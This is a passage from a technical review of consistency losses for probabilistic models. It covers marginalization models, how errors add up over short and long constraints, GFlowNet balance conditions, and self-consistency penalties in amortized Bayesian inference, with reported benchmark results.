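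The repeats act as weights. In the list of 74 billion, a check with nothing observed appears 371,589,120 times and a check with six variables observed appears 69,120 times. An even draw from that list is therefore 5,376 times as likely to pick the first check as the second, which keeps the number of observed variables balanced across draws. Drawing evenly from the 393,660 distinct checks would leave each of the other variables observed with probability K/(K+1), where K is the number of values a variable can take. This probability is two thirds for yes-or-no variables and more than 99% for pixel values, so an image network would hardly ever be trained on a mask with few observed variables.

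When data are available, Liu and colleagues train in two stages. They first train the conditional network on the data, as they would an any-order model. They then freeze it and fit the marginal network to it with the consistency loss alone. Maximizing the marginal network's likelihood directly doesn't work well, because its outputs don't have to add up to 1, so it can keep raising the probability of every training example. They prove that the two stages solve the original problem if the networks are flexible enough to represent any distribution.

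The frozen conditionals serve as the fixed reference, but they can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose they come from the rain network, whose two routes to "rain and wet" give 0.27 and 0.30, and the sampler only draws rainy days with wet ground. The marginal network has one output for the pair, so it cannot match both. Each of the two orders has two steps, and the lowest loss spreads the log gap of 0.105 evenly over these four constraints, at about 0.026 each. The marginal network then outputs about 0.285 for the pair. Sampling one order more often would move this output toward that order's result, so sampling orders uniformly gives a compromise among all routes.

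### Likelihood, correlation and speed

Liu and colleagues compared their models with any-order models that have no marginal network and must multiply up to N conditionals to get one probability. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small color photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32), and 250-character passages from Wikipedia (Text8). In the table, lower likelihood loss is better, and the times are for a batch of examples.

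| Data | Loss in bits per variable, both models | Correlation, marginalization model | Correlation, any-order model | Time, marginalization model | Time, any-order model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.146 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.018 s | 132 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.495 s | 2,401 s |
| ImageNet32 | 3.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.243 s | 4,995 s |
| Text8 | 1.48 | 0.945 | 0.987 | 0.005 s | 41.4 s |

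The speed-up is about 4,000 to 8,000 times. The equal likelihoods are less informative because they come from the conditional network, which trains the same way as the any-order model. A *probabilistic circuit*, a model whose structure guarantees exact marginals, was about as fast on MNIST, at 0.015 seconds, but its perfect coherence made it less accurate there, with a likelihood loss of 0.187 bits and a correlation of only 0.75.

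The correlations compare each model's log probabilities with those of the any-order model. For the any-order model itself, they compare its log probabilities under two random orders. On partly hidden digits, which test the marginals more directly, the correlation was 0.995 for the marginalization model and 0.997 for the any-order model.

A high correlation can hide large errors. It doesn't change if every log probability shifts by the same amount, and a few bad answers barely affect it when the examples' log probabilities are far apart. Liu and colleagues screened out examples with similar likelihoods before computing correlations in batches of 16, using a threshold of 10 in log probability for photographs and text. If 16 examples have true log probabilities spaced exactly 10 apart and the model gets one near the middle wrong by 10, that example's probability is off by a factor of about 22,000,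 but the correlation is still 0.999.

We therefore can't infer the worst residual, or even the average one, from the correlation. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also report an average self-consistency error of about 0.3 in log probability, or a factor of 1.35 in probability. This is small compared with a whole image's log probability of around −6,000, but it could matter a great deal when dividing two marginals to find the probability of a single pixel. Klötergens and colleagues use a stricter measure for their table models, the total variation distance between two predictions that should be identical.

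### Unfamiliar data

Three further tests used data unlike the training examples. In the first, Liu and colleagues hid parts of MNIST digits and had a model fill them in. The correlation on these synthetic digits was 0.993 for both kinds of model.

The second test used text passages of 300 characters, compared with 250 in training. The marginalization model reached a correlation of 0.944 in 0.006 seconds. A faster version of the any-order model, which fills in several characters at once, reached 0.931 with ten steps in 12 seconds and 0.970 with twenty steps in 23 seconds. The marginalization model's absolute errors grew on the longer passages while their spread stayed about the same, a shift that correlation does not measure.

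The third, harder test compared the probabilities that a model trained on drug-like molecules assigned to two molecules, a type of cancer drug and a light-sensitive compound for electronics. Across 1,000 pairs, the model gave the drug the higher probability 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the any-order model. Training with uniform masks generalized reasonably well to new data, but none of these tests included a search for the queries on which the model does worst.

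### Known energy functions and the penalty weight

When training uses a known energy function instead of data, the two-stage method requires too much computation because fitting the conditionals takes N evaluations per example. Liu and colleagues instead train both networks together. They minimize the mismatch between the marginal network and the known distribution, plus λ times the consistency loss.

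They tested this on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbors. With 100 spins, the marginalization model's likelihood loss was 0.80 bits per spin, compared with 0.79 for a model that always fills in the grid in one order and 0.78 for a GFlowNet, so handling all orders increased the loss only slightly. With 900 spins, the fixed-order model ran out of memory, while the marginalization model reached 0.83 bits, compared with 1.00 for random guessing.

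In joint training on the 100-spin model, a wide range of small values for the weight λ worked best, and large values made the results worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that with a small λ, the network first matches the known distribution and then removes contradictions, while with a large λ it becomes consistent first, which leaves it less freedom to fit anything. On MNIST, joint training also did better with a small λ, but it took about 80 passes through the data to converge, compared with 20 for the two-stage method.

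A small λ, however, can leave the marginals wrongly scaled. In a test on a checkerboard pattern encoded in 32 bits, λ = 10,000 made the marginals match the sums they should equal. With λ = 100, they were off by a constant factor, and rescaling them to add up to 1 made them almost exactly right. The error therefore matters only to users who need the probabilities themselves rather than comparisons between them.

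### Newer marginal networks

In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics*, Du, Nam and colleagues (2026) used the same loss with random orders for Ising models of up to 400 spins and copper–gold alloys of up to 128 atoms. They set λ to 100, whereas Liu and colleagues used 4 for their Ising models, so the best value evidently differs between set-ups.

Du and colleagues could list all 65,536 arrangements of a 16-atom alloy. The model's free energies, which depend on a sum over every arrangement, were nearly identical to the exact ones. For 128 atoms, errors were typically below 0.005 electronvolts per atom. The model did worse on the 400-spin magnet. Near and below the temperature at which the spins line up, it captured the tendency of most spins to point the same way, up or down, but it didn't reproduce the right mixture of the two. All these tests rely on complete arrangements,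 so they provide little evidence about the marginals of partial ones.

A model trained on a 15-by-15 grid could fill in a 20-by-20 grid piece by piece, treating spins already placed in the overlap as observed. Because the model was trained on all orders, nobody had to predict those masks in advance. Its samples were more reliable over a wide range of conditions than those of a model trained directly on the larger grid.

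da Silva, Mesquita and Lahlou (2026), in *Particle GFlowNets*, prove that a marginalization model that satisfies all its constraints and matches its target is a GFlowNet that receives the order of construction as an input. They also identify a bias in joint training. The method estimates the mismatch with the known distribution from the conditional network's samples, as if they came from the marginal network, and this is only correct once the two networks agree.

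They fix this by setting the marginal network's output for each complete object to its known reward and training on consistency alone. The consistency constraints then include the known rewards. If every residual is zero, each partial object's output must equal the total reward of all its completions, so the network can no longer reach zero loss with uninformative answers.

Da Silva and colleagues also abandon the uniform step in their own method. They remove a random number of components from a complete object of N components, drawing that number from a Poisson distribution with an average of log N. For 100 components, this removes about 4.6 on average, compared with about 50 for a uniform step. This concentrates training near the known rewards. But the chance of removing at least half the components is below 10⁻³², so a network that has to answer questions from a few known facts would need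 a different sampler. The method trained faster than a standard GFlowNet on long problems, but it also generates its training objects differently, so the step distribution may not be the reason.

### Coverage and wasted draws

Sampling orders and steps uniformly covers sparse queries thoroughly. With 100 variables, a run of ten million sampled constraints includes each pair of observed variables about 20 times. It has practically no chance of including any particular half-full mask, because there are about 10²⁹ of them. If users ask about 1,000 specific half-full masks, the network will almost certainly have trained on none of them, so its answers will depend on how well it generalizes from similar masks.

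Many draws also teach the network little. Suppose the variables form a chain in which each depends directly only on its neighbors, as when each day's weather depends on the past only through the day before. Once both neighbors of a variable are known, the other variables don't affect its probability. In a random order, a variable comes after both its neighbors one time in three. About a third of all draws therefore test the same small set of conditional probabilities, with different irrelevant conditions added. The network has to learn to ignore those conditions, but once it has, most of these draws are wasted.

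Yang and colleagues use such a chain to prove that sampling orders uniformly can also reduce accuracy. In their example, all predictions share an output layer of limited size. This layer can exactly represent how each variable depends on its neighbor, so a model that follows the chain can learn the true distribution. Random orders often skip a neighbor, so the model must average over the missing variable, and the output layer cannot represent the result exactly. The average loss over random orders therefore stays above the loss along the chain, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

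The proof concerns likelihood training and compares training on random orders with training a model that only has to predict along the chain. A network that must answer arbitrary queries has to make the harder predictions too, so the gap follows from its generality and isn't a reason to stop sampling them. The argument against uniform orders is stronger when users need only some of the queries. Shih and colleagues therefore depart from uniform orders in MAC, tuning the training masks to the queries the model will face.

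## Short and long constraints

The product rule can link two queries that differ by one variable or two that differ by fifty. Marginalization models train only on one-variable constraints, which take little compute to check. If all of these hold exactly, the network's answers are coherent. In practice they hold only approximately, and the small errors can add up to a large contradiction between queries many steps apart.

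### What one-step constraints imply

Write M(S) for the network's probability that a set S of variables takes particular values, and C(i|S) for its probability of a particular value of one more variable i, given those values. The one-step constraint is

M(S) · C(i|S) = M(S and i)

Suppose this holds for every set, every next variable and every combination of values. Suppose also that the conditionals are normalized, meaning that C(i|S) adds up to 1 over the values of i, and that M(nothing) = 1. Adding up both sides over the values of i gives

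M(S) = Σ M(S and i)

which is the sum rule for one variable. Repeating this for each remaining variable shows that M(S) is the sum of M over all complete combinations that fit S. If S is empty, the sum is 1, so the outputs for complete combinations form a joint distribution, and every M(S) is one of its marginals. The conditionals, for one variable or several, then follow as ratios of these marginals wherever the denominator isn't zero.

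Normalization is essential here because a network that answers 1 to everything satisfies every one-step constraint (1 · 1 = 1) but violates the sum rule. The condition on M(nothing) is less strict. Liu and colleagues note that designers can leave this output free and use it as the normalizing constant.

### How small errors add up

The log residual of one step is log M(S) + log C(i|S) − log M(S and i). Along a path that adds n variables one at a time, each intermediate marginal appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so adding up the residuals leaves

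r₁ + … + rₙ = log M(start) + Σ log C − log M(end)

The residual of the long constraint, which links the two ends directly, is the sum of the residuals at each step. If each of 100 steps has a residual of 0.01, the sum is 1.0, and the two sides of the long constraint differ by a factor of about 2.7. If the step errors are instead independent with mean zero and a typical size of 0.01, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between every pair of step errors raises the typical total to 0.33.

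Errors in the same direction can arise in ordinary training. Suppose data or a known energy function fixes the marginals at both ends of a 100-step path, and the conditionals along the path disagree with those marginals by a total of 1.0. Minimizing the one-step loss spreads this gap evenly across the steps, as it does when a marginal network is trained on frozen conditionals. Each step then has a residual of 0.01, and the loss is only 0.0001.

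*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava et al., 2026) warns that fixing one inconsistency can easily create others out of view. On this path, for example, raising one intermediate log marginal by 0.01 removes the residual before it but doubles the one after it, so the total stays at 1.0. Only changes to the conditionals or the marginals at the ends can reduce the total, and one-step training gives these small gradients. The gradient of a squared one-step residual with respect to its log conditional is 0.02, compared with 2.0 for the squared residual of the whole path. Penalizing only short constraints can therefore leave large contradictions between distant queries for a long time.

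Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of an action, usually by training each estimate to match the next reward plus the estimate for the next step. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting errors accumulate in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so a small training loss does not guarantee accurate values. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measures the one-step training error and the error against the true values, and concludes that errors do accumulate in practice and can substantially reduce performance on long tasks.

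Longer targets help in Q-learning, but they add a bias because the recorded actions may differ from those the current policy would choose. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), performance fell as ordinary multi-step targets got longer. Its method keeps the one-step loss and adds penalties for violations over longer stretches. The product rule has no such bias because it holds exactly for any number of variables. Long constraints in a consistency loss can still have noisy gradients and take more computation to evaluate.

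### Three balance conditions

GFlowNets offer the closest evidence on how constraint length affects training. R(x) is the reward of a complete object x, and the partial objects on the way to it are called *states*. The forward policy P_F(s′|s) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the backward policy P_B(s|s′) gives the probability that s′ came from s. The flow F(s) estimates how much of the total reward passes through s, and F(x) = R(x) for a complete object.

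*Detailed balance* constrains one step:

F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

*Subtrajectory balance* constrains any segment of a path, from state s_m to state s_n:

F(s_m) · Π P_F(s_{i+1}|s_i) = F(s_n) · Π P_B(s_i|s_{i+1})

where both products run over the steps of the segment. *Trajectory balance* constrains the whole path, with Z as a learned estimate of the total reward:

Z · Π P_F(s_{i+1}|s_i) = R(x) · Π P_B(s_i|s_{i+1})

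Each loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. *Trajectory balance* (2022) describes the choice of loss in terms of *hubs*, the states for which the model estimates a flow. Detailed balance makes every state a hub, while trajectory balance makes only the initial state one. *From discrete-time policies to continuous-time diffusion samplers* (2025) gives the same three conditions for samplers that turn random noise into a sample step by step.

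Liu and colleagues show that the one-step product constraint is equivalent to detailed balance when a GFlowNet adds variables in a uniformly random order and the backward policy removes them at random. The flows then equal the marginals up to a constant. If the order is given, each step has only one way back, so P_B is 1 and the two equations have the same form.

Hu and colleagues show that a segment's residual is the sum of its one-step residuals, as in the product-rule case. They also report a one-step version of Lei and colleagues' bound on the total variation distance. If c limits only the one-step residuals, the bound rises from 1 − e^(−2c) to 1 − e^(−2Lc), where L is the length of the longest path. For c = 0.01 and L = 100, the whole-path bound is about 0.02 and the one-step bound is about 0.86.

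### Bias, variance and measured results

Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, argue that neither extreme is best for training. When several paths share their first steps up to a state s and then diverge, trajectory balance compares the shared part with a different random continuation each time, which makes its gradient noisy. A constraint on a segment ending at s uses the learned flow F(s) instead of the continuation, which removes noise but introduces bias while F(s) is inaccurate.

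Their loss is a weighted average over all segments of a sampled path, with each segment weighted by λ^length. At λ = 1, all segments have equal weight. Only single steps count as λ approaches zero, which gives detailed balance, and only the whole path counts as λ grows without limit.

To measure the trade-off, Madan and colleagues trained a GFlowNet on an 8-by-8 grid and compared gradients from 64 paths with gradients from 1,024. The small-batch gradient matched its own large-batch version best for detailed balance and worst for trajectory balance, with subtrajectory balance in between. They then used the large-batch trajectory-balance gradient as the reference for all three. Midway through training, small-batch gradients from subtrajectory balance matched this reference better than those from trajectory balance itself, because the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

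On every larger grid, subtrajectory balance reached the target distribution faster than trajectory balance. When Madan and colleagues made rewards away from the corners very small, trajectory balance did not find all the high-reward regions on any grid larger than 8 by 8. They also tested sequence design, scoring 2,048 generated sequences with a network that predicts the desired property. The table gives the average reward of the best 100, with standard errors over three runs. The one-step column covers detailed balance and flow matching, which equates the flow into and out of each state.

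| Task | Subtrajectory balance | Trajectory balance | One-step objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides, up to 60 amino acids | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| Fluorescent proteins, 237 amino acids | 1.18 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.19 | 0.30 ± 0.08 |

The advantage over one-step training is larger for the longer sequences, as expected if errors accumulate. But the two tasks also have different rewards, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length, and the score measures the best samples rather than the accuracy of the whole distribution. A test on drug-like molecules measured accuracy more directly, using the correlation between log reward and the log probability of generating each molecule. Subtrajectory balance again did better than both extremes, and λ = 1 worked especially well.

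The best λ was 0.9 on the grids, 0.99 for proteins and 1.9 for peptides. On a 60-step path, a λ of 1.9 gives an average segment length of about 58, so training is close to trajectory balance. On the 237-step protein paths, a λ of 0.99 gives an average of about 54. Since 0.99 was the largest value tried for proteins, a higher one might have worked better. On the grids, training only on segments of up to four steps still performed well, so constraints don't always need to span the whole path.

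### Newer qualifications

Using more segments is not always better. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) examines sequence generators that can stop after any symbol. In its version of subtrajectory balance, each segment's equation includes the probabilities of stopping at the segment's two ends. Many overlapping segments therefore constrain the same outputs in different ways. These constraints are hard to satisfy together, and their gradients accumulate on those outputs.

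Overlap also changes which steps get the most training. Hu and colleagues count how many segments contain each step. On a 100-step path, the first step belongs to 100 segments and a middle step to 2,550. In a consistency loss, weighting all segments equally would therefore give half-full masks more weight than sparse ones, even if the orders are random.

Long constraints alone can also leave too much undetermined. *Generative Flow Networks* points out that satisfying subtrajectory conditions is not, in general, enough to define a valid flow. Madan and colleagues' loss avoids this because its segments include every individual step. For a marginal network, whole-path constraints in every order would make all the conditionals agree with one joint distribution, but they never involve M(S) for a partly observed set, so the network could output any value for it and still have zero loss.

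Samiei and colleagues suggest dividing the squared residual in trajectory balance by the path's length. This keeps the minimum the same, and training converged better in their initial experiments. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) still describes ordinary trajectory balance as a popular choice, and the Teacher method for error-proportional sampling uses it too.

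### Choosing lengths for a consistency loss

These results suggest mixing lengths. With 100 variables, a sampler could work as follows:

1. Draw a complete set of values and a random order, as for a marginalization model.
2. Draw a length of 1 with probability 1/2, or 10 or 100 with probability 1/4 each.
3. Cut the order into consecutive blocks of that length and pick one at random.
4. Compute the block's residual, square it and divide by the length.

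Cutting the order into blocks gives every step the same chance of being included. Dividing by length keeps long blocks from dominating the loss just because they contain more steps. If step errors are independent with a typical size of 0.01, the divided loss averages 0.0001 at every length. If the errors all have the same sign, the divided loss is still 0.0001 for one step but 0.01 for 100 steps, so long constraints still penalize systematic errors.

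This sampler includes every one-step constraint, so zero loss provably implies coherence, given normalized conditionals and M(nothing) = 1. It also gives a better guarantee when the loss isn't zero. With 100 steps, a one-step loss of 0.0001 allows an average squared whole-path residual of up to 100² · 0.0001 = 1. If the mixed loss is 0.0001, the whole-path part can contribute at most that much, so the average squared residual is at most 4 · 100 · 0.0001 = 0.04, which is a root-mean-square residual of at most 0.2. However, the mixed loss may be harder to reduce, and longer blocks need more computation. A one-step check takes three network outputs and a 100-step check takes 102. On average, a draw from this sampler needs about ten times as many outputs as one-step sampling.

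Mixing short and long constraints might speed up training, but the support for this is an analogy with GFlowNets. A GFlowNet has a known reward at the end of each path, and long constraints carry that information back to earlier steps. A consistency loss without an anchor has no such information. The analogy is closer when a known energy function fixes the probabilities of complete combinations.

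The trade-off also changes when a marginal network learns from frozen conditionals. A long constraint that starts with nothing observed then gives log M(S) a direct target, the sum of the log conditionals. For given values, that target varies only when different orders give different sums, so the noise that makes trajectory balance difficult may be much smaller. Liu and colleagues trained only on one-step constraints, so their results don't show whether longer ones would help.

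Designers can check whether a network needs long constraints by measuring how its errors combine over many steps. Suppose the average squared one-step residual is 0.0001. Over 100 steps, the average squared residual would be about 0.01 if the errors were independent with mean zero, and 1 if they were fully aligned. A measured value near 0.01 suggests one-step sampling is adequate for the paths tested, while a value much closer to 1 is a reason to include longer constraints.

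## Choosing the values and datasets where the penalty applies

In simulation-based Bayesian inference, a simulator turns *parameters*, such as how fast a disease spreads, into data, such as weekly case counts. The network estimates how probable each parameter value is, given the data. Every query has the same mask, with the data observed and the parameters hidden, so the sampler only chooses which datasets to condition on and which parameter values to compare.

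### The marginal-likelihood constraint

Write θ for the parameters and x for a dataset. The *prior* p(θ) is the probability of the parameters before seeing any data, the *likelihood* p(x|θ) is the probability of the data given the parameters, and the *posterior* p(θ|x) is what the network has to estimate. The *marginal likelihood* p(x) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. By the product rule, p(x) · p(θ|x) = p(θ) · p(x|θ), and dividing by the posterior gives

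p(x) = p(θ) · p(x|θ) / p(θ|x)

The left side doesn't depend on θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ.

The rain network fails this test when rain is the parameter and wet ground is the data. The prior times the likelihood is 0.27 for rain and 0.14 for no rain, and the network's posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives two different estimates of the marginal likelihood, 0.27/0.6 = 0.45 and 0.14/0.4 = 0.35. The correct posterior would give 0.41 both times.

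Calculating p(x) directly would require a sum over all parameter values, but checking whether the estimates agree does not. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, therefore penalize the variance of the log estimate. With p̂ for the network's posterior, the loss for one dataset is

loss(x) = Var_θ [log p(θ) + log p(x|θ) − log p̂(θ|x)]

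Variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so this penalty is a consistency loss in which each constraint links the network's outputs at two parameter values.

If the prior and likelihood are known formulas, zero variance guarantees accuracy as well as coherence. Zero variance means the ratio is constant, so p̂(θ|x) equals p(θ) · p(x|θ) divided by some constant. Since p̂ must add up to 1 over all values of θ, that constant has to be p(x), and p̂ is the exact posterior. Answering 0.5 to everything no longer gives zero variance. In the rain example, it gives two different estimates of p(x), 0.54 and 0.28.

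In ordinary training, the simulator draws θ from the prior and generates x, and the network learns to give that θ a high probability. The derivation of the penalty never uses the θ that produced x, so the penalty also works on *unlabeled* data, such as real measurements whose true parameters nobody knows. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that adding the penalty leaves the correct answer unchanged, no matter where the datasets come from.

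### Which parameter values to compare

The variance also depends on the distribution from which training draws θ, called the *proposal*. By the support argument, any proposal that covers every possible parameter value gives the same minimizer. In practice, though, the proposal determines which errors a small batch of draws will reveal.

The prior is an obvious choice for drawing parameter values because it is fixed and covers all of them, but it becomes inefficient as the number of parameters grows. If the data narrow each parameter down to a tenth of its prior range, one prior draw in ten lands in the plausible region when there is one parameter, but only about one in ten billion does when there are ten. Nearly all comparisons would then be between parameter values with negligible posterior probability, where large log differences may not matter.

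Schmitt and colleagues instead draw θ from the network's current posterior estimate, because they expect the largest deviations where that estimate puts most of its probability. Mishra and colleagues do the same in all their experiments. Neither study compares this choice with drawing from the prior.

The current estimate is very poor early in training, so Schmitt and colleagues recommend starting with the penalty switched off. In their first experiment, the penalty's weight was 0 for the first 5 of 35 passes through the training data and 1 afterwards. When they repeated the experiment with a learned likelihood, they waited 20 passes before turning it on. For a task with images, Mishra and colleagues raised the weight gradually from 0 to 1 between passes 21 and 40.

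Drawing from the current estimate also affects which errors training corrects. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) analyze half of this variance under any proposal. They prove that its gradient equals that of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p̂ to the true posterior if the draws come from the current estimate and training treats them as fixed numbers. This divergence averages log(p̂/p) over the network's own samples, so a region where p̂ is close to zero contributes very little. The ordinary simulation loss averages over the true posterior, so it heavily penalizes missing a plausible region. But it only applies to simulated datasets, so it can't supplement the penalty on real data.

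For example, suppose the true posterior splits its probability equally between two separate regions, but the network gives the second region only one part in a million. Within each region, its estimate has the right shape. In the first region, every estimate of the marginal likelihood is about half the true value, so the estimates all agree. In the second, they are about 500,000 times the true value. Only about one in 62,500 batches of 16 draws from the network's estimate would include the second region, so the penalty would almost always be zero. Drawing equally from both regions would give the log estimates a variance of about 48.

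Drawing half the values from the current estimate and half from the prior could reduce this risk. The loss under the current estimate would then be at most twice the mixture's loss, as with mixed query distributions. The prior draws might also land in regions the network has missed, though with many parameters they rarely would. Schmitt and colleagues leave other proposals to future research, so this idea comes from the theory and has not been tested.

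### Gains from few simulations

Schmitt and colleagues apply the penalty to the same simulated datasets as the ordinary loss. The penalty adds information about how probable each dataset is under parameter values other than the one that produced it. This should help most when simulations are scarce.

They measured accuracy with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero when their distributions match. On the "two moons" benchmark, whose posterior consists of two crescents, a network trained with the penalty on 512 simulations was about as accurate as one trained without it on 4,096. Its results also varied less across five training runs. On a task of locating a hidden signal source, the penalty reduced the discrepancy from 0.39 to 0.27 with 1,024 simulations.

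The number of parameter draws per dataset mattered in only some tasks. For the signal source, going from 5 to 500 draws generally made little difference. For a time series with 160 values, more draws helped steadily:

| Parameter draws per dataset | Discrepancy from reference posterior |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

Estimates of the marginal likelihood improved even more. On two moons with 4,096 simulations, the average width of the 95% interval for the log estimate fell from 10.2 to 1.1. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than the posterior discrepancies, because the penalty directly rewards estimates that agree with each other, while the discrepancies compare the network with a separate reference. In all these comparisons, the test data came from the same simulator as the training data.

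### Real data unlike the simulations

Mishra and colleagues train on simulated datasets with the ordinary loss and on unlabeled datasets with the penalty. Their simplest test has ten parameters with prior means of zero, and each observation is a parameter plus noise. They trained the network on 1,024 labeled simulations and 32 unlabeled datasets centered at 3. Without the penalty, the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero width when the test data were centered at 2 or beyond. With the penalty, the posterior remained nearly exact even when the test data were several standard deviations from any training data.

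Just four unlabeled datasets produced a clear improvement. With 100 parameters, the penalty still helped substantially but no longer gave nearly exact answers. The penalty didn't provide this robustness when the unlabeled data were centered at zero, like the simulations. It may have worked far from the training data partly because the problem is so simple. The correct posterior mean is always half the observed value, so a network that learns this rule near 0 and 3 can easily extend it.

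Their second test used annual air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. The model had five parameters per country, and training used 1,024 simulations. Mishra and colleagues compared the network's posteriors with those from Stan, a slower program that samples from the posterior without a trained network. They measured the difference by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging their results over the five parameters gives:

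| Countries in the penalty | Average distance from Stan, all 15 countries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.120 |
| 8 | 0.078 |
| 15 | 0.011 |

The gain is almost proportional to the number of countries included. If all countries had started with the same error, and the penalty completely corrected the included countries and did nothing for the others, the averages would be 0.121 with four countries and 0.077 with eight. These are nearly the measured values, so the averages provide little evidence that the benefit spreads to other countries.

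*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* uses the same data to estimate marginal likelihoods and reports results for the excluded countries separately. When the penalty used data from eight countries, the estimates improved mainly for those eight. Estimates for the other seven were still better than without the penalty, but not exact. The same pattern appeared in a word-recognition experiment with 17 participants when the penalty used data from ten of them.

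Unlabeled data can also come from running the simulator on a wider range of parameters. For a model of a nerve cell's voltage, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,024 unlabeled series this way. The penalty reduced prediction errors for almost all of 1,000 test series from outside the original range. Adding these simulations to the ordinary loss would have changed the prior the network learned. The penalty avoids this because it always uses the intended prior.

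The penalty trains the network to match what the stated model implies, even if that model is wrong. If passenger numbers don't follow the assumed equation, a perfectly trained network will still report the posterior that this equation implies. Some other methods for handling unfamiliar data estimate something other than this posterior. For example, *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a method that learns to translate real observations into ones that resemble simulations, with the advantage that it doesn't need a likelihood formula.

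### Simulated or real data for the penalty

Mishra and colleagues also compared the two sources of data on the air traffic problem. All three networks in the table used 40,960 simulations for ordinary training, and the distances are again averages over the five parameters.

| Data used for the penalty | Average distance from Stan |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.124 |
| 32 simulated datasets | 0.236 |
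| Real data from all 15 countries | 0.016 |

Applying the penalty to simulated data made the results worse for four of the five parameters. This is consistent with the gains that Schmitt and colleagues found, because their test data resembled the simulations. The comparison favors real data, though, because the penalty used the same 15 countries as the test. It shows that the penalty can correct a network's answers on the datasets it is applied to, but not how well the penalty will work on a new country.

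Researchers can legitimately apply the penalty to the datasets they want to analyze, because it never uses those datasets' true parameters. But if every new dataset requires more training, an amortized estimator loses much of its benefit.

### Data that arrive over time

Training only on the newest datasets can undo earlier improvements. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) trained a network on simulations and then, with only the penalty, on ten regression problems in sequence (one simulated, nine real). When each stage used only the current problem, the network's answers to earlier problems deteriorated so much that it did worse overall than after training on simulations alone.

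Each problem had ten subsets of data, and keeping one subset from each earlier problem in the penalty prevented most of the forgetting. In a version of the air traffic problem where countries arrived one at a time, storing data from at least seven countries worked well, and storing fewer gave worse results. The method chooses which datasets to keep by grouping those with similar estimated parameters and keeping one representative of each group.

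Where privacy rules prevent storing old data, training can instead penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier datasets. This also reduced forgetting, but generally less than keeping old data did. Forgetting was not a noticeable problem across eight psychology datasets with similar response times and accuracy. The researchers suggest that forgetting depends on how much the datasets differ, so a varied collection needs more careful sampling.

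### When the likelihood is also learned

Many simulators can generate data but have no formula for the likelihood. A second network can learn to estimate it, but the penalty can then be zero even when both networks are wrong. Suppose the posterior network always gives rain its prior probability of 0.3, regardless of whether the ground is wet, and the likelihood network gives wet ground a probability of 0.5 whether or not it rained. The two estimates of the marginal likelihood are 0.3 · 0.5/0.3 and 0.7 · 0.5/0.7. Both equal 0.5, so their variance is zero even though neither network has learned how rain and wet ground are related. Mishra and colleagues give the general version of this counterexample.

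Ordinary training on simulations rules out this solution for simulated data, but it doesn't make the likelihood network accurate on real data that look different. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* lets the penalty adjust only the posterior network. This keeps the penalty from making the likelihood network uninformative, but the posterior network then learns to match the likelihood network's errors.

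The penalty helped much less when the likelihood was learned than when it was known. In the word-recognition experiment, applying the penalty to all 17 participants gave essentially exact marginal likelihoods when the likelihood was known, but no improvement when it was learned. On the air traffic data with a learned likelihood, the penalty improved the estimates somewhat, but they still had large errors.

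Learned likelihoods worked better for Schmitt and colleagues, including on two moons and the time series. Their test data came from the simulator, so the likelihood network had trained on similar examples. Mishra and colleagues also found clear gains in their ten-parameter problem, although the posterior's width remained biased. In a further test on blurred images of the digit zero, they learned both the prior and the likelihood. Adding the penalty on 400 unlabeled images produced smoother and more faithful reconstructions of other images. They showed this with examples and did not compare the posteriors with an exact reference.

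A learned likelihood also requires choosing which parameters to simulate. Its network can train on parameters from any distribution, because the likelihood of data at a given θ doesn't depend on how often the prior produces that θ. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* varied the width of the prior during training. A wider prior made the penalty noticeably more useful in one test problem but had little effect in another. The paper also suggests, but does not test, repeatedly running the simulator on parameters drawn from the current posterior estimate and retraining the likelihood network on the results. This would concentrate simulations where the penalty needs an accurate likelihood.

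## Weighting toward the queries expected in use

Designers who can predict what users will ask can train mostly on those queries. The main studies of this strategy use likelihood losses, whose targets come from data. They show how best to allocate a network's limited capacity, but not whether its answers stop contradicting each other.

### One route per mask

An any-order model can multiply its one-variable conditionals in any order, so it defines the joint probability of three variables in six ways. Shih and colleagues argue that learning all six wastes capacity. Their method, MAC (Mask-tuned Arbitrary Conditional models), keeps one order for each mask and trains most on the conditionals needed to answer the expected queries.

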